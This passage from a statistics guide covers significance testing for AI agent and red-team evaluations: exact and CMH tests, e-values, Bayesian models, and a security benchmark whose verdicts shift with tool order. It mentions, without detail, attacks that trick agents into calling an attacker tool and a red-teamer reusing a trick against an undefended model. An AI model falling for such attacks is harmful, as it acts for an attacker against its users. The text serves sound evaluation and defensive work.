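The factor containing *p* depends only on the total *t*, so it is the same for every split with that total and cancels, leaving the hypergeometric formula. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know or estimate how hard the task is. If A's odds of success are *r* times B's, the baseline still cancels, but an extra factor of *r*^*a* remains. Cancelling the baseline avoids the incidental-parameter problem, which comes from estimating a separate baseline for every episode.

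### The eight episodes once more

A *conditional exact test* fixes the total number of successes in each episode and adds up A's successes across episodes. In episode 1 of the data set, six of the eight trials succeeded, so A could have had 2, 3 or 4 successes, with probabilities 6/28, 16/28 and 6/28. In episode 2, five trials succeeded, so A could have had 1, 2, 3 or 4, with probabilities 4/56, 24/56, 24/56 and 4/56. A's total over both episodes is 8 only if it gets 4 in each, with probability 6/28 × 4/56 = 1.5%. A total of 7 can come from 4 + 3 or 3 + 4, with a combined probability of 13.3%. Adding the remaining episodes one at a time in the same way, a calculation called *convolution*, gives the distribution of A's total over all eight episodes.

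That total can range from 4 to 29, with an average of 16.5. A total of 21 or more has a probability of 2.49%, and by symmetry so does a total of 12 or less. Together, these give a two-sided p-value of 0.0497.

An evaluator with a 5% threshold would thus report a barely significant improvement using the conditional exact test, but no significant improvement using the sign-flip test. Glimm (2026), in *The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test as a test of the average treatment effect*, points out that shuffling arm labels within each group gives the same conditional distribution. The conditional exact test is therefore a randomisation test with the trial as its unit, while the sign-flip test uses the episode. If the evaluator isn't confident that trials within an episode are independent, the sign-flip p-value of 0.078 is safer.

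### The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test

The *Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel (CMH) test* is the large-sample version. It keeps the fixed totals but replaces the convolution with a bell curve. For episode *k*, let *a*ₖ be A's successes, *t*ₖ the successes in both arms, *n*₁ₖ and *n*₀ₖ the trials in each arm, and *n*ₖ the trials in both. The statistic is

*X*² = [ Σ (*a*ₖ − *n*₁ₖ*t*ₖ/*n*ₖ) ]² / Σ [ *n*₁ₖ*n*₀ₖ*t*ₖ(*n*ₖ − *t*ₖ) / (*n*ₖ²(*n*ₖ − 1)) ].

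The top compares A's successes with the hypergeometric average, and the bottom adds up the hypergeometric variances. In the eight-episode data these are:

| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes, both arms | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 33 |
| Successes, arm A | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 21 |
| Expected for A | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 16.5 |
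| Variance | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 4.25 |

So *X*² = 4.5²/4.25 = 4.76, and a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom gives a p-value of 0.029.

Software may give a different answer. In the statistical language R, the test applies a *continuity correction* by default, and the exact version is an option (R Project, *Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel Chi-Squared Test for Count Data*). The correction subtracts 0.5 from the difference of 4.5 before squaring, because successes come in whole numbers. This lowers *X*² to 3.76 and raises the p-value to 0.052.

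The *mid-p* version is a compromise between the exact and the uncorrected result. It counts only half the probability of the observed result, plus all the probability of more extreme ones. A total of exactly 21 has a probability of 1.80% and a total of 22 or more 0.69%, so the two-sided mid-p value is 2 × (0.90% + 0.69%), or 0.032. Neighboring totals would have given these p-values:

| Successes for A | Exact | CMH, corrected | Mid-p | CMH, uncorrected |
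|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.142 | 0.146 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| 21 | 0.0497 | 0.052 | 0.032 | 0.029 |
| 22 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

The corrected test approximates the exact test, and the uncorrected test approximates the mid-p test. With these episode totals, the exact, mid-p and uncorrected tests all reject at 21 but not at 20, so each has a false positive rate of 4.97%. The corrected test does not reject until 22, so its rate is only 1.4%. With other totals, the false positive rates of the mid-p and uncorrected tests can exceed 5%. Agresti nevertheless cites comparisons in which mid-p versions of Fisher's test kept closer to their nominal level than the usual large-sample tests did.

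Kim and Agresti (1995) explain that fixing more totals leaves the statistic with fewer possible values, which makes the exact test stricter. Adding up the counts from several episodes makes the test less strict, because the sum can take many more values than any one episode's count.

Large-sample approximations can be unreliable when one outcome is rare, even with many observations. Agresti describes a study of 32,574 pregnancies that compared malformations across five levels of alcohol consumption, with only one malformation in each of the two highest levels. Two standard chi-square tests gave p-values of 0.017 and 0.190, while exact versions of the same tests gave 0.034 and 0.139. Red-team results have the same structure when very few attacks succeed.

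### Effects that differ between episodes

The CMH test works best when the arms differ in the same direction in every episode, because opposite differences cancel in the sum. If the odds ratio is the same in every episode, the Mantel-Haenszel formula estimates it as Σ(*a*ₖ × B's failures/*n*ₖ) divided by Σ(B's successes × A's failures/*n*ₖ). For the eight-episode data, the estimate is 53/17, or about 3.1.

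Analysts sometimes run a separate test of whether the odds ratio is constant. *AgentRoom* (2026) compared single coding agents with groups of agents in a shared workspace, over 12 combinations of model and task. For failures in which the agent abandoned the work, the estimated odds ratio was 13.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 48. The test for differences in the odds ratio between combinations gave a p-value of 0.92. This doesn't show that the odds ratio was the same in every combination, because some had no abandoned runs and so provide no information about it.

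An exact test for a constant odds ratio can't reject when its fixed totals allow only one set of results. This happens in Agresti's analysis of decisions on promoting computer specialists in three months of 1974. None of the Black candidates (7, 7 and 8 in the three months) were promoted, while 4 of 20, 4 of 17 and 2 of 15 white candidates were. The conditional exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.026, but the exact test for a constant odds ratio gives 1.0. Many people may have been candidates in more than one month, but Agresti had no data on this and treated the decisions as independent.

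### Many very short episodes

The CMH test remains reliable as short episodes accumulate. Its formula uses the exact mean and variance of A's successes given each episode's total number of successes, so adding episodes doesn't compound small errors. The test only requires enough informative trials across all episodes for the sum of A's successes to be approximately normal.

Glimm also gives a simpler formula for large groups that in effect replaces *n*ₖ − 1 with *n*ₖ. On the eight-episode data, this formula lowers the p-value from 0.029 to 0.020. With one trial per arm, it doubles *X*², the same error that comes from fitting a separate baseline for every episode.

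When each arm has one trial per episode, the conditional exact test becomes the exact version of *McNemar's test*. It ignores episodes in which both trials succeed or both fail, and treats the rest as tosses of a fair coin. In the earlier example, where only A succeeded in 25 episodes and only B in 15, the exact p-value is 0.154 and the mid-p value is 0.117. The uncorrected CMH formula reduces to (25 − 15)²/(25 + 15) = 2.5, which gives a p-value of 0.114.

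This uncorrected version has a false positive rate of 3.8% with 40 informative episodes, 5.7% with 100 and 5.4% with 1,000, compared with 15% to 19% for the test with fitted baselines.

Glimm compared the CMH test with a *Wald test*, which divides the same estimated difference by a standard error based on the observed success rate in each arm of each group. The simulations imitate clinical trials with 100 or 200 patients in four or eight groups, and each setting has 100,000 simulated trials. Some of the false positive rates for a one-sided test with a nominal level of 2.5% were:

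| Groups | Patients | Arm sizes | CMH | Wald |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | equal | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| 8 | 100 | equal | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 100 | 2 to 1 | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| 8 | 100 | 2 to 1 | 2.3% | 4.0% |

The Wald test over-rejected in every setting. In a small group, one arm can easily have only successes or only failures, and the formula estimates that arm's variance as zero. The CMH test pools both arms when it estimates the variance, which makes a zero estimate less likely. In the last setting, the Wald test appeared to detect a true improvement of 18 percentage points more often than the CMH test, 48.9% of the time against 41.2%. Once Glimm adjusted both tests to the same false positive rate, the CMH test detected the improvement slightly more often, 42.5% of the time against 40.2%.

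These trials had at most eight groups, with an average of at least 12 patients each, so they don't directly cover hundreds of episodes with a few trials each. The calculation for single trials above is better evidence for that case.

### What still has to be independent

Correlation that comes from a task being easy or hard for both agents is not a problem for these tests, because fixing the total removes the shared difficulty. Correlation from a cause that affects only one arm of an episode raises the false positive rate. For example, a red-teamer might find a trick against the undefended model and keep using it for the rest of that arm's trials. If there are many episodes and the four trials in each arm have a correlation of 0.3 beyond their shared difficulty, the CMH test and the conditional exact test both have a false positive rate of about 18%.

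The same applies when the evaluator claims that neither agent is better on average but allows each to be better on some tasks. Glimm shows in simulations that the CMH test with equal-sized arms keeps its level for this claim too, but the simulations draw patients one at a time. When an evaluation draws whole tasks and repeats each one several times, the CMH test can over-reject much as the pooled test did.

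*Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of attacks on healthcare agents, shows one way to handle episodes that may not be independent. It ran 20 attack scenarios on five models under both an insecure design and a redesigned one, and applied McNemar's exact test to the resulting 100 pairs. Because all five models faced the same scenarios, the study also counted how many models each attack succeeded against under each design. It then ran a sign test on those counts, treating each scenario as one observation.

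### Combining p-values instead

An evaluator could also run Fisher's exact test in each episode and combine the p-values. *Fisher's method* sums −2 ln *p* over *M* episodes and compares the total with a chi-square distribution with 2*M* degrees of freedom. *Stouffer's method* converts each p-value into a z-score, sums the z-scores and divides by √*M*. Both methods assume that under the null hypothesis a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

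Short episodes violate this assumption because their p-values can take only a few values and are too high on average. For an episode with four trials per arm and four successes in total, the one-sided exact p-value averages 0.68 under the null hypothesis instead of 0.5. The eight episodes have one-sided p-values of 0.21, 0.50, 0.50, 0.07, 0.76, 0.50, 0.93 and 0.24. Fisher's method combines these into a p-value of 0.45, and Stouffer's method gives 0.39. The conditional exact test gives 0.025 on the same data.

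In the promotion example, the chance that no Black candidate would be promoted was 28% in July, 22% in August and 42% in September. Assuming the months were independent, the chance of all three is the product, 0.026. This was the most extreme outcome possible, but Fisher's method gives a p-value of 0.29.

With one trial per arm in each episode, Fisher's method cannot detect that A is better. An episode that A wins has a one-sided p-value of 0.5 and adds 1.39 to the sum, but the chi-square distribution used for comparison has a mean of 2 per episode. Even if A won all 1,000 episodes, the sum would be 1,386, well below the mean of 2,000. Stouffer's method fails if B wins even one episode, because that episode's p-value is 1, which corresponds to a z-score of minus infinity.

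Approximate p-values can also cause the opposite error. The uncorrected two-sided CMH test gives a p-value of 0.317 for an episode with a single success, whichever agent achieved it. Each such episode adds 2.30 to Fisher's sum, so 1,000 of them always add up to 2,296. This exceeds the critical value of 2,105, so the difference between the agents counts as significant even if each wins 500 episodes.

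Stouffer's method works better with mid-p values in each episode. It then gives a one-sided p-value of 0.030 on the eight-episode data, close to the exact 0.025, but doesn't guarantee control of the false positive rate. A better solution is to use any combined statistic the evaluator prefers and build its reference distribution by shuffling labels within episodes.

### A CMH statistic with shuffled labels

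Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, a study of AI agents that shop through a graphical interface. More reasoning made the agents less likely to accept a preselected product (86% instead of 92%) but slightly more likely to choose one labeled as having the highest customer satisfaction (98% instead of 96%). They first checked whether the reasoning setting had an effect by asking six models to count letters in words. Each model answered each of five questions 100 times with reasoning off and 100 times with it on, for a total of 6,000 calls. Accuracy was 80.3% with reasoning off and 99.3% with it on.

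The 30 combinations of model and question served as episodes. Halimeh and colleagues tested each model's CMH statistic by shuffling the "on" and "off" labels within each question 20,000 times. They used shuffling throughout so that the choice between an exact and an approximate test would not depend on how sparse the data were. The combined test over all 30 episodes gave a p-value below 0.001. Pooling all 6,000 calls into a single test would have given a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which the team dismissed as a gross overstatement.

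In 18 of the 30 cells, every answer was right under both settings, so those cells dropped out of the test. Both Claude models had perfect scores, so the study reports them as untestable rather than as showing no effect. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the p-value was 0.014 after a correction for testing four models. All of the evidence for that result comes from one question, the number of r's in "raspberry", which the model got wrong in 7 of 100 calls without reasoning and never with reasoning.

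Halimeh and colleagues also reduced each cell to one observation. Accuracy improved in 12 cells and fell in none, which gives a p-value of 0.0005 on a sign test and 0.0022 on a test that also ranks the sizes of the improvements. They describe both tests as immune to clustering, but this is true only of clustering among calls within a cell. The 12 cells come from just four models and four questions. If results for the same model share a cause, there are only four independent units and the sign-test p-value is 0.125. Grouping the cells by question gives the same figure. The effect is beyond doubt for these models and words, since GPT-5.4 went from 0 to 100 correct answers out of 100 in one cell. The evidence that it extends to other models or words is much weaker than the p-value of 0.0005 would imply.

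## What does an exact test not guarantee, and when is another method better?

An exact test guarantees its false positive rate only under the null hypothesis that justifies its reference list. For a test that reassigns arm labels, that hypothesis is that the labels make no difference to the results. But evaluators usually want to make a claim about averages, such as that agent A is better than agent B overall. If the averages are equal but the agents differ in other ways, an exact test at the 5% level can reject far more than 5% of the time.

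### Sharp and weak null hypotheses

*Randomization Restrictions* (Chipman, Sverdlov and Uschner, 2025), a study of clinical trials, defines the two hypotheses through *potential outcomes*. Each unit *i* has an outcome *Yᵢ*(1) under one arm and *Yᵢ*(0) under the other. The *sharp null* is that *Yᵢ*(1) = *Yᵢ*(0) for every unit, while the *weak null* is only that the average of *Yᵢ*(1) equals the average of *Yᵢ*(0). Under the sharp null, but not the weak null, the analyst knows what every other assignment of labels would have produced, because each unit's unobserved outcome equals its observed one.

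Suppose agent A always solves half of all tasks and never solves the other half, while agent B solves every task 50% of the time. Their average success rates are equal, so the weak null is true, but their success rates differ on every task, so the sharp null is false for each one. Each agent attempts its own random sample of tasks, four times per task, and the evaluator shuffles the agent labels among whole tasks. A task's score, the fraction of its four attempts that succeed, has a variance of 0.25 for A and 0.25/4 = 0.0625 for B.

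With 20 tasks for A and 80 for B, the gap between the two averages has a true variance of 0.25/20 + 0.0625/80 = 0.0133. Shuffling mixes the scores, so that both arms draw from a pool with a variance of 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.1. The shuffled gaps therefore have a variance of 0.1 × (1/20 + 1/80) = 0.0063, less than half the true value. The result depends on which agent has more tasks:

| Tasks for A | Tasks for B | True standard deviation of the gap | Standard deviation after shuffling | False positive rate |
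|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 11.5 points | 7.9 points | 18% |
| 50 | 50 | 7.9 points | 7.9 points | 5% |
| 80 | 20 | 7.9 points | 11.5 points | 0.4% |

Collecting more tasks in the same 1:4 ratio leaves the 18% unchanged. Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, prove that a permutation test of means is reliable in large samples only if the groups are the same size or have equal variances. They also warn that the test can get the direction of a difference wrong. If A were very slightly worse than B in the first row, the test would still show A to be significantly better about 9% of the time.

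Equal numbers of tasks per arm are thus a cheap protection, and most evaluations have them because both agents attempt the same tasks.

Even when the sharp null is the right hypothesis, the guarantee has two limits. First, the reference list has to contain the assignments that the experimenter could have made. If she balanced the order of the arms within blocks of four sessions, the analyst may reshuffle only within those blocks. Second, the conclusion covers only the units in the experiment. As Chipman and colleagues put it, the test accounts for the chance in who got which treatment but not in who took part. Extending the result to other tasks requires a further assumption, for example that the evaluator drew the tasks at random.

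### Shuffling a standardized difference

Chung and Romano's remedy is to *studentise* the statistic, which means dividing it by its own standard error. For two means, the analyst uses

(*average of A* − *average of B*) / √(*s*²_A/*m* + *s*²_B/*n*),

where *m* and *n* are the numbers of tasks and *s*² is the variance of the scores in each arm. She recalculates the top and the bottom for every shuffle. In the 20-to-80 example, this brings the false positive rate down from 18% to about 5%.

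If the two arms have identical distributions, the test is still exact, because the analyst may choose any statistic. If only the averages are equal, the false positive rate approaches 5% as the samples grow, so the weak null gets no more than the kind of guarantee that a large-sample test offers. Chung and Romano show how slow the approach can be in a simulation that compares medians. Both groups came from normal distributions with the same median, but one had a wider spread. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejected this often:

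| Group sizes | Not studentised | Studentised |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10.8% | 8.0% |
| 13 and 21 | 15.2% | 14.6% |
| 101 and 101 | 23.1% | 6.2% |
| 401 and 401 | 22.5% | 5.3% |

Studentising needs more observations for medians than for means, because a median's standard error is hard to estimate from a few observations. In a simulation in *Randomization Inference* (2024), the studentised difference in means rejected at approximately the correct rate where the plain difference rejected too often. According to *Permutation Tests at Nonparametric Rates* (2021), the studentised test has the same large-sample power against small effects as a test that takes its critical value from the theoretical curve.

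When group sizes are unequal, there is little reason to shuffle raw differences instead of studentised ones. But studentising doesn't fix every statistic. *Prepivoted permutation tests* (2021) explains that it works only if the studentised statistic's distribution no longer depends on unknown features of the data. The largest of several *t*-statistics doesn't meet this condition, because its distribution depends on how the measurements correlate. An evaluator who tests accuracy, cost and safety together and reports the largest difference would need a further correction.

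### Skewed differences

Paired data avoid the problem of unequal group sizes, but the symmetry that the sign-flip test needs can fail when the differences are skewed.

An update to an agent might add one success per ten attempts on 90% of tasks and remove nine per ten on the other 10%. The average change would be 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. If an evaluator tests the update on eight random tasks, there is a 43% chance that she draws none of the tasks it makes worse. All eight differences are then +1, and the sign-flip p-value is 2/256, or 0.008. She reports an improvement in this case, so her false positive rate for a claim about the average is 43%.

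Rejecting the sharp null is correct here because the update changes every task, but the rejection is not evidence of an average gain across tasks in general. Studentising can't help because it leaves the order of the sign patterns unchanged, as the eight-episode data showed earlier.

The false positive rate in this example falls as episodes are added, to 12% with 20 tasks and 7% with 200. When the true average is zero, flipping the signs gives sums with about the right spread, so the excess false positives come only from skew, which matters less as the number of episodes grows. An evaluator of a defence or a software update should probably expect this kind of skew, since such changes often help a little in most cases and fail badly in a few.

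### The price of discrete data

Exact tests can lose a lot of power on small counts because they are so strict. Suppose two agents each get one trial per paired episode, and eight episodes have a winner. At the 5% level, the exact McNemar test rejects only if one agent wins all eight, which happens 0.8% of the time if the agents are equally good. If agent A truly wins 90% of such episodes, the test detects this only 43% of the time. The mid-p version also rejects when one agent wins seven of the eight, which raises the power to 81% but also raises the false positive rate to 7.0%.

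In theory an analyst can raise the false-positive rate to exactly 5% by deciding borderline cases at random, and Chung and Romano define their permutation test this way. The eight-episode data have 128 sign patterns, and 5% of 128 is 6.4. Two patterns are more extreme than the observed sum of 9, and eight are exactly as extreme, so the test would reject with probability (6.4 − 2)/8 = 55%. Two people with the same data could therefore reach opposite conclusions, and few evaluators would want to publish a finding that depended on a random draw.

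### Choices made after seeing the data

The guarantee assumes that the analyst would have done the same calculation whatever the labels had been. If she decides to test only whether A is better after seeing that A is ahead, she would have tested whether B is better had B been ahead. A valid test has to apply the same rule to every sign pattern, which means counting both tails. The eight-episode p-value then rises from 0.039 to 0.078.

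The same repair works for any choice that follows a fixed rule. If she calculates three statistics and keeps the one with the smallest p-value, she can use that p-value as her statistic and find its distribution over all the relabelings. The repair doesn't work if she chooses the independent unit after seeing the results, because the right unit doesn't depend on the scores.

### Stopping early

Evaluators often look at results as they come in and stop when the difference becomes significant. Each look gives chance another opportunity. With a test that has a 5% false positive rate at any single look, and equally spaced looks at a growing data set, the chance of at least one false positive is:

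| Number of looks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% |

Someone who never stops looking will eventually reject a true null hypothesis.

Exact tests also produce too many false positives when an evaluator tests repeatedly as episodes come in, although their strictness partly offsets this. If an evaluator runs a sign test after every episode from the sixth to the twelfth, and each episode has a winner, the false positive rate is at most 3.9% for any single test, but the chance of at least one false positive is 7.1%. Fixing the number of episodes in advance solves the problem. So does dividing the 5% among a planned number of tests, for example 1% for each of five.

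### Evidence that multiplies

*E-values* let an evaluator check the results as often as she likes without planning the checks in advance. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Improved E-Value Thresholds with Applications to Multiple and Sequential Testing*, define an e-value as a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. Large values are evidence against the null. If the null is true, an e-value can reach 20 at most 5% of the time, since otherwise those cases alone would push its average above 1. This is Markov's inequality, and it makes 20 the threshold for a 5% test.

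In the eight-episode data, let *d* be A's successes minus B's in an episode, which lies between −4 and +4. The null hypothesis is that A is no better than B on average over the population of tasks. Then

*E* = 1 + *d*/5

is an e-value, because it is never negative and averages at most 1. It works like a fair bet on A, which gains when A does better and loses when A does worse. If the evaluator draws the tasks independently, the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values, so she can multiply the e-values of successive episodes:

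| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | +2 | +1 | +1 | +3 | 0 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| E-value | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Product so far | 1.40 | 1.68 | 2.02 | 3.23 | 3.23 | 3.87 | 3.10 | 4.34 |

The product ends at 4.34, well short of 20. But she can keep adding episodes and check after each one, because Ville's inequality limits the chance that the product *ever* reaches 20 to 5% if the null hypothesis is true. She can also change the size of the bet between episodes, provided she sets it before seeing the next result. The e-values don't have to be fully independent, as long as each one averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis, given everything that came before.

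This particular e-value does not require symmetry. For the update that breaks one task in ten, the bet is 1 + *d*/10, which equals 1.1 on most tasks and 0.1 on a broken one. After eight tasks in a row that each gain one success, the product is only 2.1, whereas the sign-flip test gave a p-value of 0.008. Reaching 20 would take 32 such tasks in a row from the start, which happens 3.4% of the time. The test of the weak null is valid at any sample size because the scores have known limits and the tasks are drawn at random.

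Multiplying e-values has less power than the sign-flip test. If eight further episodes repeated the results above, the one-sided sign-flip p-value for all 16 would be 0.0025, while the product of e-values would be 18.8, still not enough to reject. Dependence between tasks reduces power further. If two tasks come from the same scenario, the evaluator can average their e-values and then multiply the averages across scenarios. This works because an average of e-values has an expected value of at most 1 even when they are dependent. With the eight tasks grouped into four scenarios, as before, the product falls from 4.34 to 2.20.

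Some of the lost power comes from Markov's inequality, which allows for a worst case in which the e-value is either exactly 20 or exactly zero. Shen and colleagues show that a lower threshold is safe if the e-value has a smooth distribution under the null. If its density never changes faster than a slope of *L*, the threshold for a test at level *α* becomes

(1/*α*) × (1 − √2 (1 − *α*)^(3/2) / (3√*L*)),

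for *L* of at least 4/9. With *L* = 1 and a 5% level, that is 11.3 instead of 20. This formula is for a single test, and they use a different construction for repeated looks. It also doesn't apply to e-values built from counts of successes, which take only a few separate values and so have no density. E-values therefore suit expensive evaluations whose length nobody can fix in advance. When the number of episodes is fixed, the sign-flip test is usually more powerful.

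### Recommendations for 15 to 100 items

An evaluator may reasonably accept an approximate test if simulations show that it performs well on data like hers. Arawjo ran such simulations for evaluations with 15 to 100 items and built the results into *evalstats*, a free package that chooses a method automatically. The simulations covered pass-or-fail results, continuous scores and ratings on a five-point scale, using artificial data and samples from real benchmark results.

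For two models on the same pass-or-fail items, the package uses the mid-p version of McNemar's test for the p-value and a *Bonett-Price interval* for the size of the difference. The interval adds one imaginary item that only A solves and one that only B solves, then applies the ordinary formula. With *a* and *b* real items of each kind out of *n*, let *p* = (*a* + 1)/(*n* + 2) and *q* = (*b* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The 95% interval is

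*p* − *q* ± 1.96 √( (*p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)²) / (*n* + 2) ).

If two models get the same 20 items right, this interval runs from −13 to +13 percentage points, while the standard interval has zero width. In the simulations, this interval had better worst-case coverage than the paired Bayesian interval of Bowyer and colleagues.

Arawjo strongly advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. They were almost always too narrow, and for paired pass-or-fail data none of them reached 95% coverage even with 100 items. In one demonstration, Arawjo had a small model sort 120 support tickets with each of eight prompts, then repeatedly drew 20 of the tickets to simulate small evaluations. The intervals from the simplest bootstrap contained the true difference between two prompts 88% of the time, and those from a more elaborate version did so 82% of the time.

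The recommended intervals were instead too wide. After a correction for comparing all 28 pairs of prompts, at least one interval missed the true difference in only 0.6% of draws. But with 20 tickets, the intervals ruled out the worst prompt only 3% of the time, compared with 97% with 80 tickets. Picking the prompt with the highest score on 20 tickets gave a suboptimal one 43% of the time.

The simulations of paired intervals used 300 replicates, so a measured coverage of 95% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. That is precise enough to show that the bootstrap performs poorly, but it leaves some doubt about close rankings between good methods. The package does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items, which excludes the eight-episode data. It offers intervals for repeated runs of each item, but Arawjo leaves validating them to future work. The tested recommendations therefore cover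 one score per item, not many episodes with a few trials each. An evaluator could average each episode's trials into one score and use the methods for continuous data.

Neither an exact test nor a well-chosen approximation can correct bad scores. Arawjo demonstrates this with six language models that graded 860 student essays on four topics. The models' average grades agreed substantially with those of human raters (a weighted kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement). A standard rank test for a difference between topics gave a p-value of 0.0002 on the model grades and 0.47 on the human grades. The models were a little too generous on one topic and too harsh on another, and the test correctly detected the resulting difference in their grades.

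The remedy is *prediction-powered inference*. Humans grade a random subset, here 30 essays per topic, and the analyst uses their grades to estimate the models' bias in each group. The analyst then removes that bias and widens the uncertainty to account for the correction, which here raised the p-value to 0.31. Over 300 random choices of the subset, the corrected test found a significant difference 5% of the time.

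### Modelling the variation between tasks

Hierarchical Bayesian models can estimate what a p-value can't, such as how large an improvement is, how it varies with difficulty and what to expect on a new task. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents AISI's framework and software for fitting these models to AI evaluations. In the paper's simplest example, the number of correct answers in domain *j* follows a binomial distribution with success rate *pⱼ*. The logarithm of the odds, ln(*pⱼ*/(1 − *pⱼ*)), comes from a bell curve shared by all domains. The analyst specifies prior distributions for the center and width of that curve, and the software finds which values fit both the priors and the data.

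Because the domains share a curve, each one's estimate also uses data from the others, which statisticians call *partial pooling*. Agent A succeeded in all four trials of episode 1, which suggests a success rate of 100%. If its success rates across tasks follow a Beta(4, 2) distribution, which has an average of 67%, combining this with the four successes gives an estimate of (4 + 4)/(6 + 4) = 80%. Unlike the within-episode variance formula from earlier, the model doesn't imply that A can never fail the task.

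This example is a *beta-binomial* model, in which the success rate itself varies according to a beta distribution. For *N* trials with an average success rate of *p*, the number of successes has a variance of

*Np*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*N* − 1)/(*κ* + 1)).

The last factor is the design effect for a correlation of 1/(*κ* + 1), where the *concentration* *κ* is the sum of the two beta parameters. When *κ* is small, results vary much more than they would in independent trials with a common success rate, which is called *overdispersion*.

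Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, add overdispersion to a *Rasch model*, which gives every agent an ability and every task a difficulty and sets the log-odds of success to ability minus difficulty. The overdispersed version fitted markedly better on both AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The ranking of the agents hardly changed (a correlation of at least 0.995), but standard approaches substantially underestimated the uncertainty, which matters when two agents are close.

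Two other evaluations gave similar results. On GAIA, according to the summary of the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES*, a beta-binomial model fitted better than a binomial one, and the method could handle tasks that the AI models always or never solved. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover real software vulnerabilities, compared statistical models by how well they would predict left-out observations. The beta-binomial Rasch model scored 155 points higher than the binomial one on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 21. Letting vulnerabilities differ in how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones brought no further improvement.

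*HoF-Bench* interprets the result as evidence that repeated passes are correlated, but the fit alone can't show why. A beta-binomial model describes trials that influence each other and independent trials by an agent that happens to be unusually good or bad at a particular task equally well. The distinction hardly matters for a claim about new tasks, since the uncertainty is larger in both cases, but it does matter for a claim about the same tasks, because independent trials would eventually reveal each agent's true success rate on them.

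These models require more assumptions. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of prior gives the researcher freedom, and argue that stating it openly lets others criticize it. The prior matters most when there are few groups. In their example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% in coding and 84% in reasoning. The prior for the width of the shared curve makes values above 0.2 on the log-odds scale unlikely, which is about five percentage points near a success rate of 50%. With 1,257 and 6,768 questions in the two domains, the data easily outweigh the prior. With 20 questions in each, the same prior would close most of the gap between the two estimates.

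The example also shows that some of the framework's advantages don't depend on its model. The average over all questions is 78%, which Luettgau and colleagues consider an overestimate because reasoning has so many more questions. Their model puts overall performance midway between the two domains. Averaging the two domain scores gives about 66% without any model. This differs from 78% because the estimand has changed to an average that weights domains equally instead of questions.

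Their rule for declaring two models equivalent is riskier. Two models count as equivalent if the narrower of their 95% intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose one model solves 300 of 1,000 tasks, for an interval of about 27% to 33%, and another solves 3 of 5, for an interval of roughly 20% to 90%. They count as equivalent under this rule, although five tasks provide almost no information about the second model. It would be better to use the same fitted model to calculate the probability that the difference lies within a margin chosen beforehand.

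Fitting a Bayesian model also takes skill. The software draws thousands of random samples from the posterior distribution, and the analyst has to check that separate chains of samples agree and that the priors imply plausible data. Arawjo chose a mostly non-Bayesian approach for evalstats partly because priors are hard for users to construct and Bayesian methods need more computation.

An evaluator who trusts a hierarchical model's structure but not its priors can combine it with a randomisation test. She fits the model, uses its estimated difference between the arms as the test statistic, and refits it after each reassignment of the labels. Under the sharp null, the p-value is valid even if the priors are poor, although poor priors can reduce power. Hundreds of refits are slow, but for a few dozen short episodes they usually take little compute compared with running the agents.

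## How have recent benchmark and red-team studies used these tests?

A randomisation test is easiest to justify when the evaluator has drawn something at random, but most evaluators of agents don't do so deliberately. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) found an accidental random draw in a security benchmark that changed its results. They replaced it with a deliberate random draw and based exact tests on that.

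### A random number that changed the verdicts

Agent Security Bench has 400 attack cases, 40 in each of ten scenarios such as financial analysis or medical advice. In each case the agent has two ordinary tools and one attacker tool, and the attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker tool.

The benchmark's Python code stores the tool names in a *set*, which has no fixed order. Python lists the names in an order that depends on a random number called the *hash seed*, and it draws a new seed each time the program starts unless the user fixes it. So whether the agent sees the attacker tool first or last depends on the seed, not on the agent, the attack or the defence.

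Bounite and Iklassov ran seven open-weight models on servers configured to give the same output every time. Two runs with the same seed gave identical verdicts on every case. Changing the seed from 0 to 1 changed 59 of the 400 verdicts for Llama-3.1-8B, and up to 17% differed between other pairs of seeds. Most of these changes cancelled out, so the attack success rate (ASR) moved by at most 5 points.

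Tool order explains all the differences in verdict between seeds. Across the seven agents, there were 20,770 comparisons of one case under two seeds. The two seeds happened to give the same tool order in 5,439 of these, and all 1,313 differences in verdict came from the other 15,331.

Five points is at least as large as 32 of the 39 effects of prompt-based defences reported in this benchmark's original paper. The paper gives each effect as a single number with no measure of variation. It tested other models, so the comparison doesn't show that any particular reported effect is wrong.

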